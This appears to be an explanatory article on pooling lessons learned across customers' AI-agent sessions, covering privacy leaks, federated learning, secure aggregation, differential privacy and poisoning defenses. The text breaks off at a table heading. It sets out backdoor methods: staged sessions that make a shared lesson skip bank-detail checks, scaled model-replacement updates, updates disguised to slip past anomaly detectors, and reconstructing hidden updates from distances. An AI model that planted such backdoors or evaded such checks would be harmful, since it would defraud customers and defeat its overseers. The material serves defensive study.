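# Privacy of Contributing Sessions and Inspection of Pooled Agent Lessons

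## How agents learn from many customers' sessions, and what privacy and inspection each require

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It picks an action, such as a database query or a web search, reads the result, and picks the next action until the task ends. A session is the record of one task. A model can use sessions to write lessons, which are short pieces of advice for later tasks. A company that runs agents for many customers can pool these lessons, so that a fix from one customer's session helps the agents that serve the rest. Customers want their sessions kept confidential, but the pool's operator may need them to find out whether a lesson is mistaken or planted. Researchers faced this conflict before agents existed, in federated learning, where many participants train one model without handing over their data.

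In an invented example, a vendor of accounting software runs support agents for 30 companies. A clerk at one of them, a furniture wholesaler, reports that the monthly invoice export stops partway. The support agent reads the error log, queries the wholesaler's customer table and finds that the export broke at a customer whose name contains a semicolon, the character that separates columns in the exported file. The agent turns on a setting that puts quotation marks around text and runs the export again, which produces a complete file. Afterwards, a model writes a lesson: when an invoice export stops partway, look for semicolons in customer names and turn on text quoting before trying again. Agents at the other 29 companies could use this lesson the same afternoon.

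### What a session contains

The lesson fits in a sentence, but the session behind it may run to pages, most of which have nothing to do with semicolons. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, trace where an agent's work can leak: in the queries it writes, the rows that come back, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, its notes to memory and its final answer. A filter on the answer checks only the last of these. In the invoice case, the answer to the clerk (the export works now) reveals nothing private, but the rows from the customer table list the wholesaler's customers and what each owes.

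Some of this is personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, such as the clerk's name and email address. Data-protection law, in Europe the General Data Protection Regulation, gives that person rights over it. Confidential business information, such as the wholesaler's discounts and its plan to drop a supplier, need not concern any person. It is protected mostly by contracts and trade-secret law. Dotson (2026), in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, gives the example of a customer who mentions to a sales agent that the company will expand into Europe, a fact that a marketing agent could then use. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a research group whose agent writes one member's preferred crystallography methods into a shared playbook. A colleague who later asks about the group's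 activities may get an answer that reveals unpublished work.

The usual remedy is sanitizing, which means removing or replacing confidential details before a lesson leaves the contributor or enters the pool. *MemPrivacy* (2026) presents a system that does this on the user's side. A model finds the private details, replaces each with a placeholder that indicates its type, and restores the originals when the reply arrives from the cloud. A filter built for personal data will probably let through a remark about a new office in Lyon, because the remark has no recognizable form like that of a name or account number. Sensitive facts can also emerge only when an agent combines records from several sessions, and *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests memory systems on 288 synthetic cases of this kind. The same could happen in a pool with many lessons from one company, even if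 each lesson looks harmless on its own.

### From session to lesson, and on to other customers

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three stages. An agent first works through tasks, producing sessions that include failures. An extractor model then turns the sessions into a skill, an instruction file that agents load when a task needs it. Finally, the agent works on new tasks with the skill loaded. During extraction, the model notes a few patterns from each session separately, some to repeat and some to avoid. It merges these notes in groups, dropping duplicates and reconciling overlaps, and repeats the merging until one set remains. It then writes that set up as a file with a name, a description, instructions and sometimes scripts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) finds the same compression across many systems.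 After several rounds of merging, a line in the finished skill may come from one session or from forty, and a reader can't tell which from the text. Tracing the line to its sources requires provenance, a separate record of which contributors and sessions a lesson came from and how the model derived it.

Lessons can do harm even without an attacker. Huang and colleagues tested skills from five extractor models on six agent models in five kinds of task, for a total of 150 combinations. The skills improved results in 75% of the combinations and worsened them in 25%. They worsened results in 47% of the combinations for simulated household tasks, compared with 13% each for spreadsheets and software repair.

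One cause is that a model may make an error and then recommend it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Self-Confirmation Trap. In its example, the rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. An agent tries it anyway, and when the system rejects the payment, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores the advice to reorder them and retry. On simulated retail support tasks, human annotators found such errors in 22% of the lessons that an agent wrote from a single attempt of its own. The rate was 5% when two different models each did the task twice, a third model wrote lessons from all four sessions, and both of the first two models had to approve each lesson. Every task in the comparison had at least one failed attempt, so the 22% probably overstates the rate in routine work. In a separate test on one fixed set of candidate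 lessons, the two reviewers together rejected 88% of the wrong lessons but also 18% of the right ones.

A system that carries a lesson from one customer to another also has to remove whatever holds only for the first. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ShareMem around that step in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. Each user's agent stores preferences separately from procedures. After a session, a model edits the user's procedures and is instructed to replace specific values with blanks and a note on which preference to look up. The accepted edits then go to a model that maintains the shared pool. For a new task, the agent retrieves at most five procedures in total from its own store and the pool, and fills the blanks from its user's preferences.

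On a web navigation test, ShareMem raised the rate of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the model, over agents that learned only from their own user. On two other tests, it raised average scores by 0.16 to 2.91 points. Hu and colleagues also tried passing along other users' preferences as hints. On both tests that allowed this, all four models had lower average scores than with ShareMem. Up to a point, then, protecting privacy also helps keep shared lessons useful, because the other 29 companies have no use for details specific to the wholesaler.

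### Where sharing stops in the products of late 2026

Salesforce announced Agent Memory on December 3, 2026. Salesforce's *Agentic Memory*, the documentation for what is probably the same product, describes summaries of past conversations and facts and preferences about each person. The product limits every memory to a "data space", a partition within one customer's account. Salesforce's *Agentic Memory and Context in Data 360* lists uses that include technical support, where an agent can recall the steps a user has already tried. Most of this is memory about people rather than advice about procedures, though *How Agentic Memory Enables Durable, Reliable AI Agents*, by Bhonsle, Abraham and Govindarajan, also describes agents that look back at successful sessions in similar situations.

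Tencent's Team Memory, an open-source release that reached beta in August 2026, comes closer to a lesson pool. According to Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026), Team Memory turns a successful troubleshooting session into a skill that colleagues can review and share, and a console shows each item's source, version and usage. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, lists four levels of visibility, the widest of which is one team. New items start private. Kerner found nothing in the documentation on how to correct a wrong item that other agents have already used.

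As documented, both products share only within one organization. Oracle's *A typed, governed memory architecture for agents that serve many organizations* describes the same separation for vendors with many customers, with the database itself keeping one customer's agents from accessing another customer's records. But the organization in question is the one that buys the software. If the accounting vendor ran its support agents on Salesforce, the clerks of all 30 companies would be talking to agents in the vendor's account, and the vendor would have to keep the companies apart through its own settings. The vendor would also have to build any pool across the 30 companies itself.

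### Federated learning, poisoning and backdoors

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to participants, such as hospitals or phones. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is a list of proposed changes to the model's numbers. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the model: θ_new = θ + Σ (n_k / n) Δ_k, where θ is the model's numbers, Δ_k is the update from participant k, and n_k / n is that participant's share of all training examples. The data stay with the participants, but an attacker can sometimes reconstruct parts of them from an update. Designers therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, or differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one contributor's data can change the chance of any output. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou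 and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme to agents and explains why text is riskier: a readable lesson can disclose a record word for word, without the reconstruction an update would require.

Anyone who can contribute can also poison the result by sending data, updates or sessions meant to corrupt it. Averaging is a weak defense. A participant with 2% of the examples has a weight of 0.02, but can cancel out that reduction by sending an update fifty times too large, unless the server checks update sizes. In the invoice case, a fraudster with a login at one of the 30 companies could stage sessions in which the export succeeds only after the agent switches off the check on suppliers' bank details. The lesson would then recommend switching it off. A backdoor is harder to notice because the planted behavior appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. If the lesson is correct except that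 it omits the bank check for one named supplier, every test on other suppliers' invoices will pass.

### What a contributor can hide and what an inspector asks

The wholesaler might want to hide the text of its contribution, so that the vendor sees only a merged lesson. It might instead let the vendor read the text without learning which company sent it. Or it might share the text under its own name but withhold the session. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) draws a similar line between protecting a person's contribution to a group and protecting a fact or episode in that person's history, and it specifies the observer for each protection. Hiding the session from the other 29 companies doesn't hinder an inspector at the vendor. Privacy and inspection conflict when the wholesaler wants to hide the session from the vendor too. If the agent runs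 on the wholesaler's machines, the session can stay there. If the vendor hosts the agent, it already holds the session, so hiding it requires rules or hardware that stop the vendor's staff from reading it.

An inspector wants to know whether the lesson is sound, how many independent contributors support it, and whether it accurately reflects what happened in the session.

| Hidden from the operator | Is the lesson sound? | How many independent contributors support it? | Did the session really show it? |
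|---|---|---|---|
| Content of each contribution | Can test only the merged lesson | Blocked, unless a protocol can match texts unread | Blocked: no text to compare with the session |
| Identity of the contributor | Can test | Blocked: one company can pose as twelve | Can check, if the session gives no names away |
| Session behind it | Can test, without seeing the original conditions | Can count companies, but not check their evidence | Blocked |

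The vendor can test whether advice is sound without names or sessions. For example, it can put a semicolon into a dummy customer's name, follow the advice and see whether the export runs. Huang and colleagues found the 25% of harmful combinations in this way, from results on new tasks. Such tests miss backdoors, as well as faults that depend on conditions the vendor cannot reproduce.

Counting contributors helps against a lone attacker, as long as the contributors are independent. The vendor doesn't need their names, only assurance that no company is counted twice, which a single-use token for each company could provide. However, once twelve companies' agents have loaded and followed the semicolon lesson, they produce twelve new sessions that seem to confirm it. To discount those sessions, the vendor needs a record of which lessons each agent had loaded at the time.

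An inspector needs the session to tell whether a model misread what happened or made it up. Zhu and colleagues gave their reviewers every session, along with the task rules and the feedback from the tools. They did not test reviewers without the sessions, so their experiment does not measure how much the sessions help. In ShareMem, the model that maintains the shared pool receives the accepted edits and related entries already in the pool, but not the sessions. This is better for privacy, but the model can compare an edit only with other lessons, not with what happened in the session. If a vendor promises to delete sessions after a fixed period, inspectors can check lessons against them only until then. Even with the session, an inspector cannot detect a staged attack, because the fraudster's export really did succeed once the bank check was off. To catch that kind of attack, the inspector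 has to rely on the number of contributors or on a test that happens to cover bank details.

Federated learning with secure aggregation is the hardest case to inspect. The server may know who took part, but participants keep their data and secure aggregation hides their individual updates, so the server can do little beyond testing the finished model.

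## Secure aggregation: hidden updates, hidden backdoors and proofs that limit them

Secure aggregation hides updates because they can reveal training data. For example, a simple model might predict a number by multiplying each entry of a record by a weight and adding the results to a constant. If a hospital trains this model for one step on one patient, the constant changes by some amount, and each weight changes by that amount times the matching entry in the patient's record. If the constant changes by 0.2 and the weights for age and earlier hospital stays change by 10.4 and 0.6, anyone who sees the update can divide the weight changes by 0.2 to learn that the patient is 52 and has had 3 earlier stays.

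Division no longer works for a large model that trains on many records at once, but an attacker can search for data that would have produced the same update. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites several attacks that reconstruct participants' data from what they send. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) warned that a phone's latest update sometimes reveals individual words its owner typed. The word predictor trained on Reddit posts in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) suggests how. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words, make up 94% of that model. A participant's training changes only the embeddings of words in its own text, so the changed embeddings amount to a list of those words.

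To improve the model, the server needs only the average of the updates, which it can compute from their sum.

### Masks that cancel out

Bonawitz and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed a protocol that gives the server this sum and nothing else about honest participants' updates. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. One of the two adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. Suppose participants A, B and C hold 4, 7 and 1. The mask is 5 between A and B, 2 between A and C, and 9 between B and C.

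| Participant | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 5 + 2 | 11 |
| B | 7 | − 5 + 9 | 11 |
| C | 1 | − 2 − 9 | −10 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server adds 11, 11 and −10 and gets 12, the sum of the true values, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

With ordinary arithmetic, a masked message can still reveal a participant's value. If values and masks all lie between 0 and 9, A can send 27 only when its value and both its masks are 9. Real protocols avoid this with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at some limit R, as hours do on a clock. With R = 100 and masks drawn evenly from 0 to 99, A is equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99, whatever its value. C's −10 becomes 90, and 11 + 11 + 90 = 112 wraps around to 12. R must exceed the highest possible total of the values, here 27, or the result could be wrong. A real update holds thousands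 or millions of numbers, and the participant rounds each one to a whole number and masks it separately.

Each mask has to be as long as the update, and sending a separate list of a million numbers to each of 999 other phones would be far too slow. Instead, each pair of phones agrees on a short seed, and both feed it to a pseudorandom generator, a program that always turns the same seed into the same long, random-looking list. The pair gets its seed through Diffie-Hellman key agreement. One phone picks a secret number a and publishes g^a, and the other picks b and publishes g^b, where g is a public number and the arithmetic is again modular. Each phone raises the other's public number to its own secret power, and both get g^(ab). The server passes the public numbers along but cannot feasibly compute g^(ab) from them.

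Phones can also lose their connection. If C drops out after the pairs have agreed on masks, the masked values from A and B add up to 11 + 11 = 22, although their true values add up to 11. The extra 11 comes from the masks they shared with C, 2 and 9. To let the server remove these masks, each participant splits its secret key beforehand using Shamir's secret sharing and gives every other participant one share. The shares are points on a curve whose height at zero is the secret. A chosen number of points, t, determines the curve, and fewer than t reveal nothing about the secret. For t = 2, the curve is a straight line. A secret of 6 might become the line 6 + 3x, with shares 9, 12 and 15, any two of which are enough to recover 6. When C drops out, the remaining participants send the server their shares of C's key, and the server rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks and subtracts them.

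This repair creates a new leak if a participant is slow rather than gone. Suppose the server gives up on B and rebuilds B's key, and then B's 11 arrives. The server can undo both masks and read B's value, 11 + 5 − 9 = 7. To prevent this, each participant adds another mask, generated from its own seed, and distributes shares of that seed too. The server may request shares of a participant's key if the participant dropped out, or shares of its seed if its message arrived. Honest participants never release both for the same participant.

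A dishonest server could still tell some participants that B dropped out and others that B is present, and collect both kinds of share. A stricter version of the protocol adds a round in which the participants sign the list of survivors before they release any shares. It also requires a registry of participants' signing keys, because otherwise the server could invent every other participant in B's round and receive all of B's shares.

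With about a thousand participants and a million 16-bit numbers each, the protocol needed 1.73 times as much traffic as sending the updates openly. Dropouts added a larger overhead for the server. In tests with 500 participants and 100,000 numbers each, the server's computation took 2 seconds when everybody stayed, 62 seconds when 10% dropped out and 143 seconds when 30% did, because it had to recompute the masks between every missing participant and every remaining one. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reports that secure aggregation was by then in large-scale use for predictive typing.

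The guarantee covers the aggregation step and assumes that the server sends everyone the same model. Bell and colleagues describe an attack in which the server sends specially built models to chosen participants to extract their data from the result. Participants can guard against this by comparing hashes (short fingerprints) of the models they received.

### One participant replaces the model

Bonawitz and colleagues stated that their protocol does not check participants' inputs. They expected the server to notice an obviously broken sum, but not a participant who doubled its real values. In the example, C could enter 13 instead of 1. Its masked message would change from 90 to 2, and neither number looks suspicious because every masked value is equally likely. The sum would rise from 12 to 24, the same as if three honest participants held 9, 9 and 6.

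A year later, Bagdasaryan and colleagues built a backdoor attack on this weakness. The server in their setting computes

G_new = G + (η / n) Σ (L_i − G),

where G is the current model, L_i is the model that participant i has trained, n is the number of participants overall, and η sets how far one round moves the model. The attacker first trains X, a copy of G that does the ordinary task as well as before but also contains the backdoor. Submitting X − G as an update would achieve little, because the server shrinks it by the factor η/n. The attacker therefore submits (n/η)(X − G), which the server shrinks back to X − G. Late in training, the honest participants' changes are small and roughly cancel, so the new model comes out close to X. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. In both of their experiments, n/η was 100.

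One experiment trained an image classifier with 100 participants, 10 in each round. The backdoor made the classifier label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. The other experiment trained the word predictor on posts by some 80,000 Reddit users, 100 per round. Its backdoor made the predictor complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". One attacker in a single round could raise the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing performance on the ordinary task. Attackers who only poisoned their training data, without scaling the update, failed to install the backdoor in a single round.

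The backdoors faded as honest participants kept training, though even a weak one lasted more than 20 rounds. An attacker who controls several participants can submit malicious updates more often. With 8 of the 80,000 Reddit users, model replacement kept the backdoor working half the time on average. To match that, data poisoning needed 400 users according to the paper's introduction, but about 2,000 (2.5%) according to its results.

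An update a hundred times larger than normal would stand out if the server could see it, but secure aggregation gives the server only one sum per round. *CQSA* (2026) still lists this inability to inspect individual updates among the protocol's limitations. If engineers discover the backdoor later, they may be able to tell which round it arrived in, but not which of that round's 100 participants sent it. They also can't narrow the search by repeating the round without one participant, because subtracting the two sums would reveal that participant's update, which the protocol is supposed to hide. For example, if A, B and C total 12 and A and B total 11, C's value must be 1.

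Giving the server the individual updates would not settle the matter either. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained backdoored models to look normal, by minimizing

α · L_task + (1 − α) · L_anomaly,

where L_task counts errors on the ordinary task and the backdoor, L_anomaly measures how unusual the update looks to the server's detector, and α sets the balance. Honest updates vary widely because the participants' data do, and this gives a disguised update room to hide.

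Model replacement in a single round may be rarer in practice than these results suggest. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes it as effective but less realistic, because it assumes a stronger attacker and a model near the end of training. The paper describes a more realistic attack in which malicious participants build up the backdoor gradually by sending poisoned updates over many rounds.

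The server can still use some defenses that work on the sum of the updates. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists several. For example, the server can apply only the largest changes in the total and discard the rest, or it can train several models on random subsets of participants and combine their predictions by vote. Such methods can weaken a backdoor, but they don't identify who sent it.

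### Proving that a hidden update is small

Model replacement depends on an oversized update, so a size limit would stop it if the server could enforce the limit without seeing the update. A zero-knowledge proof makes this possible because it lets a verifier confirm that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues estimated that even one such proof would require more resources than their entire protocol. Three designs published between 2021 and 2023 reduced the resources needed.

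In RoFL, by Lycklama and colleagues, a participant first commits to each number w in its update by sending g^w · h^r, where g and h are public and r is random. The commitment hides w but prevents the participant from changing it later. Multiplying two commitments gives g^(w₁+w₂) · h^(r₁+r₂), a commitment to the sum, so the server can check that its total matches the participants' commitments. Each participant then proves that its committed numbers satisfy the limit.

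RoFL can limit either the largest entry in the update or the update's overall length, √(w₁² + w₂² + …). For the length limit, the participant must also prove that every entry is small, because the squares can wrap around. With R = 100, an entry of 10 has the square 100, which counts as 0, so a huge update could pass as a tiny one.

The limit must be chosen carefully because honest updates shrink as the model improves. Lycklama and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the median length of the current updates. Attackers can't move the median far if they are fewer than half of the participants. In the simplest version, participants have to disclose the lengths of their updates, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a marginal loss of privacy.

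The proofs were slow. For an image classifier with 273,000 parameters, a round with plain secure aggregation took 21 seconds, and Lycklama and colleagues estimated that proving each update's overall length was within the limit would raise this to 2,250 seconds. Compressing the updates cut this to 208 seconds but lowered accuracy from 85% to 82%. Limiting individual entries instead, and checking only a random sample of them, took 131 seconds and 24 times the traffic of plain secure aggregation. Sampling almost certainly catches an update in which at least 0.5% of the entries break the limit, but it can miss one in which only a few do.

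EIFFeL, by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, allows a much wider range of checks. It can enforce any rule that can be computed by adding and multiplying values from the update and public numbers, such as a test of whether the update points in roughly the same direction as one computed from public data. Each participant splits its update and its proof into Shamir shares, which the other participants use to check the update. The server combines their results and leaves out every update that fails. This works as long as fewer than about a third of the participants are malicious.

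A round of EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds with 100 participants, 10 of them malicious, and updates compressed to 1,000 numbers. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested four checks against seven attacks. On images of digits and clothing, the checks protected the model about as well when the updates were hidden as when they were visible. On small color photographs, accuracy fell by about 7% because the updates had to be compressed from 273,000 numbers to 10,000. The thresholds for the checks came from 10,000 public training images, and a network of hospitals may have no public data that resemble its own.

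ACORN, by Bell and colleagues, mostly at Google, replaces the separate commitments with a single short one for the whole update. This nearly eliminates the extra traffic, which stayed within 5% of plain secure aggregation in four training tasks. The added computation varied more. A round took 100 seconds instead of 21 for the 273,000-parameter classifier, and the slowdown across all four tasks ranged from 1.8 to 21 times. Bell and colleagues compared the traffic for 1,000 participants with 262,000 numbers each, up to 5% of them malicious:

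| Design | Data per participant | What happens after an invalid update |
|---|---|---|
| Open updates | 0.7 MB | Server can see it and drop it |
| Secure aggregation without checks | 1.0 MB | It enters the sum |
| RoFL | more than 51 MB | Round fails |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) | Server drops it |
| ACORN-detect | 1.0 MB | Round fails |
| ACORN-robust | 1.4 MB | Server drops it |

In the designs where the round fails, one malicious participant can hold up training for everyone. ACORN-robust avoids this by identifying that participant. However, its privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, and Bell and colleagues did not run ACORN-robust in their experiments.

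### Small updates aimed at rare inputs

Suppose 100 participants send updates of length 2 and the limit on length is 3. An attacker who wants to move the averaged model by 2 in one round needs an update of length 200. The limit cuts this to 3, which moves the model by 0.03, so the attacker would need about 67 rounds even if no other participant's training worked against the backdoor. Whether other participants' training works against it depends on which inputs the attacker has chosen.

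Lycklama and colleagues tested this with one attacker among the 30 or 40 participants in a round. In a single round, a size limit stopped all three attack strategies they tried, each of which took the limit into account. When the attacker took part in every round without a limit, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% for handwritten digits and above 80% for photographs. With a limit, the success rate of backdoors on common inputs, such as ordinary sevens or green cars, stayed below 10%.

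The limit did not stop two backdoors that relied on rare inputs. One made the model read sevens written in the European style as ones, and it reached a success rate of 50% after 75 rounds. The other made the model classify photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and it reached 50% after 500 rounds. Honest participants have hardly any such images, so their training does little to correct the model on them, and many small changes in the same direction add up. An attacker can also make a common input rare by altering it. When Lycklama and colleagues added a small pattern of pixels to ordinary images, the backdoor's success rate rose by more than 85% for digits and 25% for photographs.

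A stricter limit would not solve the problem, because the model learns about rare but honest cases in the same way. If only one hospital treats a certain disease, the model can learn about that disease only from the hospital's updates, which look to the server like an attack on rare inputs. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that size limits are still worthwhile, since an attacker among hundreds of thousands of phones will seldom be selected round after round. This reasoning does not apply to small groups. If the accounting vendor's 30 customers trained a model together, all of them, including any attacker, would probably take part in every round. An exception for one named supplier would also involve very rare inputs if no other customer received that supplier's invoices.

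The share of participants the attacker controls also matters. At 27% of each round's participants, even the backdoor on ordinary sevens succeeded more than half the time despite the limit.

### Comparing updates that no one can read

A server that sees all updates can measure each one and also look for those that differ from the rest. One rule for doing this, Krum, adds up the distances from each update to its nearest neighbors and keeps the updates with the lowest totals. *FORTA* (2025) notes that this kind of selection needs access to the updates that privacy requires hiding. Recent schemes try to get around this conflict by disclosing less than the updates themselves.

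Some schemes disclose the distances between updates. Participants hold secret shares of one another's updates and compute on those shares, so they can reveal the distances without revealing the updates. FORTA takes this approach with a modified form of Krum, so its selection depends on the distances between updates. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that BREA, an older scheme that also uses Krum, reveals every pairwise distance.

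Distances can reveal a great deal to a server that cooperates with a few participants. Let x be an honest participant's hidden update. One accomplice submits an update of all zeros, and its squared distance to x is |x|². Another submits zeros except for a 1 in position j, and its squared distance is |x|² − 2x_j + 1. Subtracting the second from the first and rearranging gives

x_j = (|x|² − |x − e_j|² + 1) / 2,

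where e_j is the second accomplice's update. For x = (3, 4), the squared distances to (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 25 and 20, and (25 − 20 + 1) / 2 = 3, the first entry of x. Every further accomplice exposes another number. Recovering a whole update of 273,000 numbers this way is impractical, but a server that wants to know whether a user typed one particular word may need only a few of them.

Other schemes disclose sums over small groups, so the server can compare the groups and leave out one that looks wrong. *DSFL* (2025) combines secure aggregation in groups with a second server, and *CQSA* sums within clusters, using a quantum protocol. A sum over ten people hides each of them less well than a sum over a hundred. If 10 of 100 participants are malicious and the server forms ten groups at random, about two-thirds of the groups will also contain at least one attacker. With groups of five, the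 share falls to about two-fifths, but each person then hides among only four others.

A second server can hold part of the secret so that neither server can read an update alone. Earlier two-server designs protect privacy only if the two operators don't combine what they hold. Lycklama and colleagues report, based on conversations with companies, that this arrangement has been hard to set up, even with an outside nonprofit as the second operator.

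Even perfectly private selection would have the weaknesses of the rule it applies. Krum favors updates that resemble the others, so it tends to discard those from a hospital with unusual patients. It can also favor updates from an attacker who imitates the majority, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their backdoor attack stronger.

### Why advice has no size to limit

Limiting the size of updates works because the harm from one update grows with its size, and the server's averaging divides that harm by the number of participants. Neither holds for written lessons. An agent that loads a bad instruction follows all of it, however many participants contributed lessons, and a short instruction can do as much harm as a long one. For example, "Check the bank details before paying" is sound advice, but adding the six words "unless the supplier is Lyon Freight" turns it into a backdoor.

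A program can convert sentences into lists of numbers and measure the distances between them, as Krum does with updates. But these lists capture a sentence's topic better than its instruction, so "always check the bank details" is often close to "never check the bank details". The exception for Lyon Freight would probably be even closer to the sound version.

In principle, a contributor could also prove in zero knowledge that a classifier accepts its hidden text. EIFFeL's approach requires the check to be public, so that honest participants can confirm in advance that they will pass. Publishing a size limit does no harm, because knowing the limit does not help an attacker exceed it, but an attacker with access to a public text classifier can reword the planted advice until the classifier accepts it, then submit it.

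Counting works for lessons as well as for numbers. Bell and colleagues designed ACORN partly for surveys in which each participant marks entries on a fixed list and proves that every mark is a 0 or a 1 and that there are no more marks than the rules allow. For a list of a million entries, this took under 80 seconds of computation on a laptop. A vendor could circulate a list of known lessons and learn that twelve companies had confirmed the one about semicolons, without learning which twelve. No company could be counted twice if each had only one registered identity. But some company must disclose a lesson's text before the vendor can list it, and a planted lesson would enter at that step.

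## Differential privacy: when it weakens and when it strengthens resistance to poisoning

Secure aggregation hides what each participant adds to a total, but comparing two totals can still reveal one participant's contribution. If the accounting vendor publishes how many companies have confirmed the semicolon lesson, and the count rises from eleven to twelve just after the furniture wholesaler joins the pool, anyone who knows the wholesaler joined can guess that one of its customers has a semicolon in its name.

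Differential privacy limits such guesses by adding random noise to whatever the system releases. Noise that a trusted server adds to the result also limits what small groups of attackers can achieve, but attackers can become stronger when each participant adds noise to its own message.

### The definition

Let M be a procedure that involves chance, such as a noisy count, and let D and D′ be two collections of data that differ only in what one contributor supplied. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

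P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

At ε = 0.1, one contributor's data can change the chance of any output by a factor of at most 1.11, so an observer learns very little about that contributor from the output. The maximum factor is 1.65 at ε = 0.5 and 148 at ε = 5. Many procedures meet only a looser version of this guarantee, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality and so allows rare exceptions.

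One company can change a count by at most 1. To protect that company's privacy, the vendor can add to the count a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.5, this noise has a standard deviation of 2.8, so a true count of 11 looks much like one of 12.

Each new release weakens privacy protection because the values of ε add up. If the vendor publishes a new noisy count every day for 30 days, each at ε = 0.5, the total ε is 15 and the factor exceeds three million. Reusing a count that is already public does not add to the total. The total is hard to track for agents because one session may send many queries to private data, and Lahjouji and Colaco list accounting for a whole session as an open problem.

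### Protecting a session or a customer

The guarantee depends on whether it covers one session or all of a contributor's sessions. Suppose the vendor protects each session at ε = 0.1 and the wholesaler contributes 200 sessions. Changing one session can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^0.1, so changing all 200 can multiply it by up to e^20, or about 485 million. The guarantee for the wholesaler as a whole is therefore only ε = 20. The same arithmetic applies to a single fact, such as the plan to drop a supplier, if it comes up in many sessions. Lin and colleagues give the general rule that when a fact affects k records, ε becomes kε and δ grows to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

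*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specialized hospital whose patients' records are similar. Noise calibrated to hide one record does not hide the pattern across all of them.

To protect a whole customer, the operator has to cap that customer's total influence and add noise scaled to that cap. According to Lin and colleagues, Google's Gboard keyboard does this for phones by limiting the size of each device's contribution and how often the device takes part. The cap also limits poisoning, because an attacker with one account can't exceed it by staging a thousand sessions.

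### Noise from a trusted server or from each contributor

With central noise, contributors send their true answers to a trusted operator, who adds noise once, to the result. With local noise, each contributor randomizes its own answer before sending it, so nobody else holds the true one. Google and Apple have both used local noise to collect statistics from users' devices (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019, *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*).

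The classic local method is randomized response. At ε = 0.5, each of the 30 companies has a 62% chance of reporting truthfully whether it has seen the semicolon problem and a 38% chance of reporting the opposite. If twelve companies have seen it, the vendor receives about 14.3 yeses on average. To estimate the true count, the vendor subtracts the 11.3 yeses it would get on average if no company had seen the problem, then multiplies the remaining 3 by about 4.1.

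This estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of about 11, compared with 2.8 for central noise. In a pool of 30 companies, a true count of 12 could easily come out as 1 or 23. Local noise works better in larger pools. With 10,000 contributors, the typical error falls to 2% of the pool size, compared with 0.03% for central noise.

### How central noise holds back a few attackers

If one contributor can multiply the chance of an outcome by at most e^ε, then k colluding contributors can multiply it by at most e^(kε), because their data can be swapped one contributor at a time. For three colluders, the factor is about 4.5 at ε = 0.5 and about 403 at ε = 2. An outcome that had a 1% chance without them could rise to at most 4.5% at ε = 0.5. At ε = 2, the calculated limit is above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the outcome.

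Suppose the vendor has a fixed list of lessons and releases one when its noisy count reaches 10. At ε = 0.5, a lesson that no company supports has a 0.34% chance of being released. Three colluding companies raise this to 1.5%, the factor of 4.5. A lesson with twelve genuine supporters is released 82% of the time.

With less noise, at ε = 2, three colluders would almost never reach the same threshold. The threshold itself stops them, even without any noise. The e^(kε) limit is useful because it holds for every differentially private procedure, including ones whose weak points nobody has found.

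In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) applied this reasoning to model training. They measured an attack by how far the trained model lies, on average, from what the attacker wants. To cut this average distance to 1/τ of its original value, the attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε training examples. Cutting it to a tenth takes at least 5 examples at ε = 0.5 and 24 at ε = 0.1. The result covers an attacker who knows all the training data and the training method, but not the random noise. It is weaker for the version of differential privacy with δ, under which the attacker might reach the target exactly.

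In their experiments, attacks on two kinds of private learner worked once the attacker could change enough examples. The attacks did less damage than the theorem allows, so either the theorem overestimates the possible damage or better attacks exist.

In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) trained a federated classifier of handwritten digits with 2,400 participants. Each round used 24 of them, including one attacker. The attacker's backdoor made the model classify any digit as a 0 if the bottom-right pixel was white.

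| Defense | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
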